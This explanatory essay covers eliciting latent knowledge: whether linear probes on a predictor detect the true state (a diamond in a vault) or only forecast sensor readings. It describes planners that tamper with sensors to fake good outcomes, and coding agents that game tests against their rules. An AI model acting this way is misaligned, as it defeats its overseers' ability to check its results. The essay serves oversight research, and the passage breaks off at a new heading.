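# Probing a predictor's internals for the true world state instead of predicted sensor readings

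## What should the probe find, and what might it find instead?

In AI safety research, eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting information out of a trained model when its internal workings contain that information but its outputs don't show it. The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, and concerns a model that forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some forecasts look good because the outcome is good, and others look good because something has made the sensors misleading. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input, might tell them apart. Researchers would train the probe on cases where they know the sensors are right, then apply it where they don't know. This works only if the probe detects the model's estimate of what is really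 happening, but it may instead detect the model's forecast of the sensor readings.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a *predictor*, which uses the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the images the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People rate these forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner searches many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast gets the best rating.

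Some robots now plan in much this way. For the humanoid robot in *WB-RSI* (2026), a model predicts camera frames for each candidate block of commands, and a scorer rates those frames, for instance by how high an object rises. The robot carries out the best candidate that passes its checks. Real sensor readings then show whether the action succeeded, so both the choice of action and the test of its success depend on the sensors.

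People can follow some of the vault's action sequences from start to finish, but many are too complicated. Among those, the search may find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a false picture in front of the camera. The forecast then shows a diamond on its pedestal, so it gets a high rating and the planner picks the sequence. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the search selects for forecasts that look good.

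Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they do not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against the security system itself is in an unstable position. They treat a human inspector as one more sensor, since a powerful system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

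The predictor's internals may also contain evidence of tampering that doesn't appear in the predicted image. Suppose a plan feeds the camera a recording from the day before, and a thief then steals the diamond from its pedestal. A predictor that considered only the contents of the room would wrongly forecast an empty pedestal, because the camera will go on showing a diamond. To predict the image correctly, the predictor has to account for the recording somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues make this argument for a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. If such a predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because of a robber's interference, the interference must show up in the probabilities it computes for those variables. A real neural network need not work like this, and one that registers the recording might still not track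 where the diamond went. But if the network does represent that the diamond is gone, people could reject the plan by reading that off, without understanding how the plan works.

### Readings, true state and tampering

The same structure appears in settings very different from the vault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines most of the terms for the general problem and introduces datasets for it, including a version of the vault in Python code. A *sensor reading* is what a camera, a test or any other instrument reports (the paper uses the word "measurement"). Each example in the datasets has several yes/no readings, and the *aggregated reading* is yes when all of them report the good outcome. The *true state* is whether the good outcome really holds, whatever the sensors show. *Tampering* means actions that make the sensors report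 a good outcome that did not happen. For example, a coding model tampers when it forces its program's tests to pass and leaves the program broken.

The definition of tampering also covers cases in which nobody touches a sensor. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a robber swaps the diamond for a look-alike between two frames of video. The camera works perfectly but the picture is misleading, so the swap counts as tampering. Sensors can also fail by accident. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about the weather using reports from a station whose wind gauge jams and from then on shows "no wind". Before the gauge jammed, repeating its reading and giving the best estimate of the wind produced much the same answers, but afterwards they don't. The paper calls a variable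 *latent* when the person asking cannot observe it directly, so the true state is latent, while the readings are observable.

People can still be sure of the true state in some cases. The *trusted set* consists of examples simple enough that people know there was no tampering and every reading matches the true state. The *untrusted set* consists of harder examples, some involving tampering, for which people have the readings but not the true state. Roger and colleagues suggest that this split could arise when developers train an AI in two stages. They first train it to imitate human demonstrations, when they still understand its actions well enough to rule out tampering. They then train it further with rewards for good results, after which its behaviour may become hard to understand.

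An example whose readings are all good is a *real positive* if the good outcome happened and a *fake positive* if it did not. Roger and colleagues avoid "true positive" and "false positive" because those terms describe a classifier's predictions rather than the example itself.

### How a linear probe learns

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which it passes on. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed training a simple classifier on one layer's activations to see what can be read from them. They compared these probes to thermometers because training a probe doesn't change the model's weights.

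Write h for the activations on one example. A linear probe has one weight for each activation, collected in a list w, and a single extra number b, the bias. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. This is logistic regression, which remains a common starting point. For example, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the baseline in a comparison of probes for detecting deception in language models.

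Training needs a label y for each example, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The probe's error on the example is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When the right answer is yes, the loss is about 0.1 for a verdict of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a verdict of 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The slope of this loss with respect to the weights is (p − y)h. Each training step moves the weights slightly against the slope, adding a small multiple of h to w on a positive example and subtracting one on a negative example. The multiple grows with the size of the error. Training continues until the average loss stops falling. Alain and Bengio note that the problem is convex, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

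For the vault, the examples come from the trusted set, and the label is the aggregated reading, which on that set matches the true state. Roger and colleagues train one of their probes this way, on a predictor whose weights they hold fixed. Training pushes w towards whatever in the activations separates trusted positives from trusted negatives. Both an estimate of where the diamond is and a forecast of the readings would do that. Roger and colleagues point out that the activations definitely contain a direction for the aggregated reading, because they trained the predictor to forecast that reading from those activations. The activations might also contain a direction for the true state.

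A linear probe also finds only information that it can extract with a weighted sum of the predictor's internal activations. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph is useful to someone standing near the lion. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), which tests models that predict several sensor streams, warns that a probe can extract a quantity that the model's forecasts ignore, so a probe's success does not prove that the predictor uses the information. It also warns that forecasts can depend on a quantity that no linear probe extracts, which means a failed probe does not prove that the information is missing.

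How serious this is depends on how the predictor represents the world. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, names the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. For example, a predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space but none for "the diamond is in the vault." Checking on the diamond would then require computing the answer from many variables. Using a linear probe means assuming that the last step of that computation is simple.

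### Two probes, four cases

A *state probe* tracks the predictor's estimate of the true state, and a *sensor probe* tracks the predictor's forecast of the aggregated reading. The table gives each probe's output for the question "is the diamond safe?", assuming the predictor's estimate and forecast are both correct.

| Diamond | Readings | Found in | State probe | Sensor probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
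| Present | All good (real positive) | Both sets | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | At least one bad | Both sets | No | No |
| Present | At least one bad | Untrusted set only | Yes | No |
| **Absent** | **All good (fake positive)** | **Untrusted set only** | **No** | **Yes: the error that matters** |

The two probes agree on every case in the trusted set. They disagree on fake positives, where a sensor probe approves a theft. They also disagree when the diamond is safe and a camera has broken, but the sensor probe's mistake then usually does little harm, because it only makes the planner pass over a good plan. This case is also rare in the data of Roger and colleagues, where a good outcome almost always comes with good readings.

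Christiano and colleagues draw a similar contrast for a reporter, an addition to the predictor that answers questions in words. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's representation of events into human terms, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. A human simulator differs from a sensor probe because a person may notice a flaw in a faked video that a yes/no reading would miss, but if the fake is good enough, both give the same wrong answer. They also warn that someone who inspects the predictor directly for the neuron that represents a diamond could instead find one that represents "human thinks there is a diamond".

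Roger and colleagues score a probe against true-state labels that they hold back from training, and they compare only real positives with fake ones. They use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake positive. Suppose three real positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake positives score 0.7 and 0.3. The real positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a probe that ranks every fake above every real positive gets 0.

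A sensor probe on a perfect predictor would have an AUROC of 0.5, since the forecast is the same "all good" in both groups. A real predictor may be less certain that a trick will work than that an untouched camera will show an untouched diamond. In that case, as Roger and colleagues observe, its forecast alone ranks real positives somewhat higher. A score a little above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a probe tracks the true state. The AUROC also doesn't provide a threshold between yes and no, so anyone acting on the probe's verdict would have to choose one.

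### What depends on the answer

The central question is which of the two probes training produces when they agree on every case in the trusted set, and whether training can be made to produce the state probe without true-state labels for fake positives. The answer matters most when the probe's verdict is used as a reward or to select plans. Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans, of which 10 protect the diamond, 40 allow it to be stolen but fake the readings, and the rest fail visibly. A sensor probe passes 50 plans, including the 40 thefts, while a state probe passes only the 10 good ones. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if training produces the human simulator, the system again has an incentive to tamper with the sensors, which the reporter was meant to prevent.

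In software, rewards commonly depend on readings alone, in the form of test results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested 20,111 agents from six frontier models on programming problems in which one visible test expects a wrong value. Correct programs fail that test, so the experiment labelled them rejected. An agent could get its work accepted by writing code that returned the wrong value, although the rules told it not to bypass tests. The researchers could distinguish correct programs from those that bypassed the test because they had chosen problems with a known fault in the tests. Nobody has that knowledge about the untrusted set, so the probe would have to supply it.

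## Why can trusted data not tell the two targets apart?

Write s(x) for the true state of an example x and m(x) for its aggregated reading, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. On the trusted set, s(x) = m(x), and the label y is that shared value. Training adds up a loss over the n examples:

L(f) = ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)

Here f is the probe, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss or any other function of the probe's output and the label. The total loss depends on f only through its outputs on these n examples. A probe that outputs s(x) and a probe that outputs m(x) agree on all of them, so they have the same total loss. More trusted examples would add the same amount to both totals. Holding back some trusted examples to test the probe doesn't help either, because both probes would pass.

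The same problem arises if we compare probabilities instead of losses. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the data's probabilities under them. That ratio is 1 here, so even a million labels would not change the odds.

The vault dataset of Roger and colleagues has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, and a tenth of the untrusted examples are fake positives. A probe that perfectly predicted the sensor readings would make no mistakes on the trusted examples but would approve 2,000 thefts among the untrusted ones.

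The two losses are exactly equal only if the predictor's estimate of the state and its forecast of the readings are both right on every trusted example. If one is wrong more often, the probe that reads the other has the lower loss. This gives no reason to expect training to produce a probe that reads the state, because developers train the predictor to forecast readings and never check its estimate of the state.

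*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem, in which a classifier can learn a shortcut, such as recognising huskies by the snow around them. If a few labelled photographs show huskies on grass, training can give those photographs extra weight to counter the shortcut. The paper calls the correlation between the shortcut and the intended concept *complete* when no labelled example separates them. The right classifier is then *underspecified*, meaning that several classifiers fit the training data but disagree on new inputs. The paper's method learns several such classifiers and leaves the choice between them for later.

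### Translating and simulating

Christiano and colleagues analyse the same tie for a reporter that answers questions in words. They suppose that the predictor and the people who label its data each reason with a Bayes net. The predictor's net has variables for the first part of the video, the actions and the second part of the video, along with many others, such as whether the diamond is in the room and the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions at their known values, works out how likely each combination of the other variables is, and outputs the probabilities for the second part of the video. The people use a different net. They watch both parts of the video, look at the actions, infer what probably happened and answer from the variables the question concerns.

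The direct translator computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. If the predictor has a variable for each point in space, the translator can search those points for the diamond, then set the people's single variable for the diamond's location, for example to "inside a robber's pack". The human simulator copies only the actions and the video, including its predicted second part, and runs the people's own reasoning on them.

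The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of contest entries on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The two worlds look identical on camera. Only the direct translator gives different answers in them, because only it uses variables that differ between them.

To compare both with a sensor probe, suppose the only reading comes from a program that checks whether a diamond appears on camera. The table shows each method's answer to "is the diamond safe?"

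| What happens | Reading | Direct translator | Human simulator | Sensor probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond or the camera | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Bad | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, and the tape shows | Good | No | No | Yes |
| A thief feeds the camera a flawless recording | Good | No | Yes | Yes |

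Christiano and colleagues allow tampering in their training data if it is obvious to the people labelling it. Their data can therefore include the taped photograph, and a reporter that only repeated the predicted sensor reading would get that example wrong. The trusted set used by Roger and colleagues contains no tampering, so it cannot rule out even that reporter.

Of the two wrong answers, a linear probe is more likely to learn the forecast of the readings, because that takes less computation. The activations already contain the forecast, but a human simulator needs a model of how people reason. A single weighted sum could hardly supply that unless the predictor had already computed what people would conclude.

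The direct translator and the human simulator behave identically on error-free training data, so Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. They think it plausible that training would find the translator, because the predictor has to infer what is happening anyway, and translating the result may be the most natural way to answer questions. But they reject this method because it could also produce a human simulator, and they want one that works however the predictor reasons.

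Some parts of a real network may work like a Bayes net, even if no real network is that tidy. It would also be strange for a method to succeed on messy predictors but fail on this simple one.

### Mistakes in the labels

A direct translator and a human simulator fit correct labels equally well, but wrong labels favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 examples and a good fake deceives them on ten. The translator disagrees with those ten labels, while the simulator reproduces them. If both reporters assign probability 0.99 to their answers, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.01 for each label they match and 4.6 for each label they miss. The total loss is about 146 for the translator and 100 for the simulator. With ten times as much data and the same error rate, the gap would be ten times as large.

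If a few fake positives get into the trusted set, they favor a sensor probe in the same way. Their labels come from the aggregated reading, so they match the sensor probe's output but not the state probe's.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so a truthful answer would go unpenalised when the person is unsure. An AI critic could also point out how the person might be wrong, so that they abstain in some cases where they would otherwise have been confidently mistaken. A higher error rate would also be acceptable if the reporter needed fewer training examples. If 10,000 were enough, the error rate would only need to be well below one in 10,000.

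"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" interprets Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, as expecting labelling errors to be a central problem for sufficiently powerful AI. The report considers errors less fundamental because training could still produce the human simulator even if every label were right.

### Labelled examples of tampering

The obvious fix is to add correctly labelled examples of tampering. A single fake positive labelled "no" would distinguish the two targets, because the sensor probe would answer "yes".

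However, whoever supplies that label must know that the good outcome did not happen, even though every sensor reports that it did. They might know this from the actions or from other evidence, but either way they have detected the tampering. If they don't detect it, they will either label the example "yes", which favours the wrong probe, or feel unsure and leave it out. The correctly labelled examples therefore include only tampering that somebody could detect.

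A probe might still learn something useful from detectable tampering. In one program from the vault dataset, a robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard. The code meant to protect the diamond has also overwritten the functions that report the vault's shine and describe its contents, so the readings for hardness, shine and contents are all good even though the diamond is gone.

A probe trained on many programs like this one, all labelled "no", might learn to track whether the diamond is there. It might instead learn to answer "yes" when the readings are good and nobody has overwritten a function. That rule fits the same labels, but it wrongly answers "yes" when a trick produces good readings without overwriting a function.

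### Three strategies for better data

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get correct labels for tampering that would deceive an ordinary observer. They test each one in a game where a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would fail. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely.

In the first strategy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and then labels the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the example "no", so a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong and a direct translator gets it right.

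The breaker responds with a better simulator, which reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. It checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor has missed it too. The direct translator also gives the wrong answer then, so no training example favours the translator over the simulator.

Later, the vault's planner might find an attack that relies on physics people don't know, such as an innocent-looking series of operations that corrupts the computer's memory. Reasoning with human concepts would not reveal this attack, so the improved simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

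The second strategy uses AI assistants to speed up science and explain the results, so that the operator can learn the missing physics and use it to devise tampering. Proposals for training such assistants include debate between AI systems and iterated amplification, which both divide hard questions into parts small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample even when they assume that all of this works.

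Gradient descent might acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than any process people can follow. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation. The paper calls for a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, and people might not be able to understand everything the predictor represents within that limit. A reporter that used the best concepts people could reach within the limit would fit all the labels, but it would miss attacks that those concepts could not explain.

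The third strategy, *imitative generalization*, searches for the change to the human Bayes net that lets people, with AI help, best predict the video, and it penalises changes that people find implausible. An operator who adopted the new net might then understand as much as the predictor represents.

But the net that predicts best might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", or its variables might have the same names but different meanings. People could then use it to predict the video very well without being able to tell whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues think people might recognise the right match between the new variables and familiar objects if they found it. They have no general way to confirm a match, though, and a simple search for one that fits the labels might return a human simulator again.

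### More sensors and more experiments

Other researchers proposed collecting evidence that the predictor never had to forecast. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano replies to several such proposals, including one to install extra sensors, leave them out of the predictor's training, and show their readings to the people who label the data. This would expose some tampering that fools the original sensors. However, a reporter could work out what the extra sensors would show and infer what a person would conclude from all the readings. It might not need to know exactly where the sensors were, since it could guess what a likely sensor would show.

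Developers could also place sensors at random, train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then ask about sensors that nobody had built. But every description in the training data would refer to a real sensor, so if the model could distinguish imaginary sensors from real ones, its training would not determine what it should predict for the imaginary ones. An AI that tampers with every sensor it finds would also have tampered with the imaginary sensor if it had existed, so a faked reading could be the correct prediction.

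Experiments run after the event face a similar difficulty. A thorough attack may have disabled the instruments needed to record the result or the machines needed to run the experiment. And if an AI proposes the experiment, running it could cause the tampering it appears to reveal.

Another hope is that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering. For example, a plan that puts a convincing picture on the camera might share most of its steps with a plan that puts an impossible picture there. People could spot the visible version and use it to recognise the hidden one. In Christiano's counterexample, an AI first installs a device that cuts the power if the AI departs from its next 50,000 planned actions. Changing one action to make the tampering visible would stop the tampering, so there would be no visible version to compare with the hidden one.

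These counterexamples are extreme by design, and they don't show that better data would fail in most real cases. Each strategy catches tampering that simpler labels would miss. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would combine varied sources of data with deliberately tricky examples. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center suspects that better data will not be enough for a solution that works in every case, and that training will probably have to depend on the model's internal structure, for instance through a penalty added to the loss.

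### An example with two coordinates

If both probes fit the labels equally well, some other feature of training must determine which one is learned. For example, suppose a linear probe reads activations with only two coordinates, one for the predictor's estimate of the true state and one for its forecast of the aggregated reading. The state coordinate is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and the sensor coordinate is 3 for yes and −3 for no. Every trusted positive is then at (1, 3), and every trusted negative is at (−1, −3). A fake positive is at (−1, 3), where the trusted set has no examples.

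A probe with weights (w₁, w₂) outputs yes if its weighted sum, or score, is above 0. The bias is zero here because the training points are symmetric. Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 give trusted positives a score of 1 and trusted negatives a score of −1. Two examples are (1, 0), which uses only the state, and (0, 1/3), which uses only the sensor forecast. These two probes have the same loss on the trusted set, but the first gives the fake positive a score of −1 and the second gives it a score of 1.

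Gradient descent arrives at one of these possibilities. If the weights start at zero, every step adds a small multiple of (1, 3), whether the example is positive or negative, so the sensor weight grows three times as fast as the state weight. The weights are (0.1, 0.3) when scaled so that a trusted positive scores 1.

These weights also have the smallest sum of squares of any that give every trusted example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Their sum is 0.1, compared with about 0.11 for the pure sensor probe and 1 for the pure state probe.

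In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that the link between gradient descent and the smallest weights also holds for logistic regression whenever some linear classifier gets every training example right. The weights keep growing, because larger weights always reduce the loss further, but their direction approaches that of the smallest separating weights. Those weights put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a way to identify one solution among infinitely many that make no training errors.

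The probe's direction converges very slowly, so stopping training early may leave it pointing somewhere else. The result also applies only to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that popular alternatives such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, lead to different solutions. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In this example it would produce (0, 1/3), the pure sensor probe.

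With the weights from gradient descent, the fake positive scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. A real positive scores 1, so both pass. The result changes if the two coordinates have different sizes:

| Size of state coordinate | Size of sensor coordinate | Weights | Real positive | Fake positive | AUROC with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
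| 3 | 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | −0.8 | 0.99 |

The last column assumes that each score also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the AUROC is the chance that a real positive scores higher than a fake one. When the coordinates are equal, the AUROC is 0.92, but the average fake positive scores exactly at the decision threshold, so the probe still approves about half of the fakes.

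If the state coordinate has size a and the sensor coordinate has size b, the fake positive scores (b² − a²) / (a² + b²). Without noise, it passes whenever b is larger than a. The labels are the same in every row of the table. The scores differ because of *salience*, how strongly a feature shows in the activations and so how readily a learning method picks it up.

Someone who knew which coordinate represented the state could enlarge it. But in a real network, each feature may be spread across thousands of activations. The trusted set doesn't show how to separate the two features, because they always change together there.

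Experiments with language models suggest that salience also matters outside such simple examples. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting true answers from a model without reliable labels for the task itself. In one method, they trained a linear probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks.

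In one task, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from a pair. The researchers added a distracting feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with that solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

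In another test, the statements had separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. The prompt was about accuracy, but nearly every method, including the probe trained on number comparisons, gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels.

Canavan and colleagues suggest salience as the explanation, but they infer which features are salient from the same results, so the results don't independently test that explanation. Their labelled statements about numbers also gave the probe no training signal for political leaning. A sensor forecast poses a harder problem because it fits every label in the trusted set.

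In the two-coordinate example, the sizes a and b come from the predictor's training, and labelling more trusted examples does not change them. If the predictor doesn't represent the true state at all, a is 0, and real and fake positives get the same score.

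## Does a predictor trained on sensor readings represent the true state at all?

Tracking the true state can make forecasting much simpler. Suppose ten yes/no sensors monitor the vault, and their readings are related only through whether the diamond is there. A predictor would need 1,023 probabilities if it treated every combination of readings separately, but only 21 if it first estimated whether the diamond is there. It would need one probability for the diamond and two for each sensor, giving the sensor's chance of a good reading with and without the diamond. The estimate also stays useful over time, because a theft at noon still affects the readings at one o'clock.

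However, training rewards only better forecasts. If a plan permanently freezes the camera feed and every other sensor, a later theft changes no reading, so a predictor that doesn't represent the theft forecasts as well as one that does. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) design models of text environments whose internal state only has to distinguish histories that lead to different later observations, not recover the environment's real state. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that this can be a problem for a planner, because two situations can have identical forecasts for every observation and still differ in reward. For the vault's owner, a safe diamond and a perfectly concealed theft are two such situations.

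### A vault with two hidden states

A *hidden Markov model* moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. Suppose the hidden states are "safe" and "gone". At each step a thief takes a safe diamond with probability 0.1, and a stolen diamond never comes back. One sensor then gives a good reading with probability 0.9 if the diamond is there and 0.2 if it isn't. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of each reading together with each new state:

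| Old state | Good reading, safe | Good reading, gone | Bad reading, safe | Bad reading, gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gone | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

A forecaster's *belief state* η lists its probability for each hidden state. After a reading x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Here T(x) is the half of the table for reading x. Suppose the forecaster starts certain that the diamond is safe, so η = (1, 0). A bad reading gives (0.09, 0.08), and dividing by the sum gives (0.53, 0.47). If the next reading is good, the entry for "safe" is 0.53 × 0.81 = 0.429, and the entry for "gone" is 0.53 × 0.02 + 0.47 × 0.20 = 0.105. Dividing by their sum gives a probability of 0.80 that the diamond is safe.

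| Readings so far | Probability that the diamond is safe | Probability that the next reading is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Bad, good | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Good, bad | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Bad, bad | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The latest reading is good in both of the first two rows, but the best forecasts differ by ten percentage points, so a forecaster that stored only the latest reading couldn't give the best forecast in both. If it stores the belief state instead, it can discard all the readings, because they affect the forecast only through that state.

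Suppose an attacker can freeze the sensor on a good reading forever. The vault then has four possible states, because the diamond can be safe or gone and the sensor can be live or frozen. Both frozen states produce good readings forever, so a predictor can merge them without losing accuracy. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and they expect networks to learn beliefs over the states of the smallest one. For this vault, the smallest model has the states "safe", "gone" and "frozen", and the "frozen" state doesn't show whether the diamond is safe or gone.

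A chance that the sensor will be repaired changes the result, though perhaps not by much. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be there or not. With a live sensor, knowing whether it is there lowers the expected cross-entropy loss on the next reading by about 0.28. If the sensor is frozen but has a 1% chance of working again by the next reading, that knowledge lowers the loss by only about 0.0016. Training then only weakly favours a predictor that tracks the diamond, and a network with limited capacity might use that capacity for something else.

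A network might also track the diamond when doing so gives it no advantage. If most thefts in its training data do affect the readings, it may learn a single method for computing the effects of a theft and apply it even after a freeze. The theory of optimal forecasting can't be used to determine whether this happens, because a predictor that tracks the diamond after a freeze has the same loss as one that doesn't.

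### Belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The belief states an ideal forecaster can reach form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations to the ideal belief state for each input, and the fractal appeared in the map's output. It emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but not when they randomly shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

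A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It has 36 belief states, and the network represented them differently even though many give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-bit forecasts. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains.) Shai and colleagues explain that a difference with no effect on the next symbol may affect a later one, so a network that discarded it would eventually predict less well. This reasoning applies to a diamond hidden behind a curtain for an hour, but not to a permanently frozen sensor, because then the difference never affects any forecast.

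These processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token (a word or part of one), the active direction had a 5% chance of switching to a neighbour on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer to predict the text without giving it the directions.

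A linear probe on the trained transformer identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew the whole process. The probe's R² for the ideal observer's belief state was 0.49. Much of that score came from recognising the current direction by its effect on the text, since a control network trained on documents in which the direction could jump anywhere reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents. Jerpelea attributes the difference between the two networks to knowledge of how the directions follow one another.

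Each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the active direction. (A nat is the unit of the cross-entropy losses above.) So a network can learn to track a hidden variable that only faintly affects what it predicts. But that effect was present throughout the training text, whereas a successful attack on the sensors removes it in the cases that matter.

### Reading physical state from world models

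A *world model* predicts how an environment changes, often under an agent's actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed three kinds (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They trained small neural networks as probes on the simulator's true values, and trained the same probes on shuffled values as a control. The probes' error was mostly between 0 and 7% of the control's for positions, and between 3 and 22% for velocities. Velocities are harder because a single image doesn't show them. When two of the models received one frame at a time instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130% of the control's.

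High probe accuracy doesn't show that forecasting produced the information. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt LeWM for a task in which a dot moves between two rooms. A linear probe recovered the dot's position with an R² of 0.998, and it did about as well on versions whose predictor had failed to learn the dynamics. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), a probe on a robot model located an object to within about 30 millimetres, and a probe on features learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, did equally well. The object was in plain view, so features learned without forecasting could locate it.

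Probes score lower on harder scenes. On a cube-handling task, *PhyLatent* (2026) reports an R² of 0.744 for the physical state in LeWM. With 1% of the probe's training data, R² was 0.268, so a probe trained on few labels can miss information that a better-trained one finds. PhyLatent's own model reached 0.874 with all the data, but it had been trained partly to predict related physical quantities.

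A probe may also find information that has little influence on the model's behaviour. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a model that plans how to push a block. Their probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in R², while their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested directly whether a model uses the information a readout finds, by removing the direction the readout relied on and measuring how much the forecasts got worse. The clearest effect came from removing the direction for contact during collisions. Removing the direction for hidden objects also hurt forecasts while objects were out of sight, but comparisons with control directions gave mixed results, so the damage may not have been specific to that direction.

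In the vault example, it matters whether the predictor uses the diamond's location to make forecasts, because information copied from the current image is available only while the image is accurate. If the predictor never uses the location, training doesn't push it to keep the location up to date once the camera stops showing the diamond.

### A ball in a closed box

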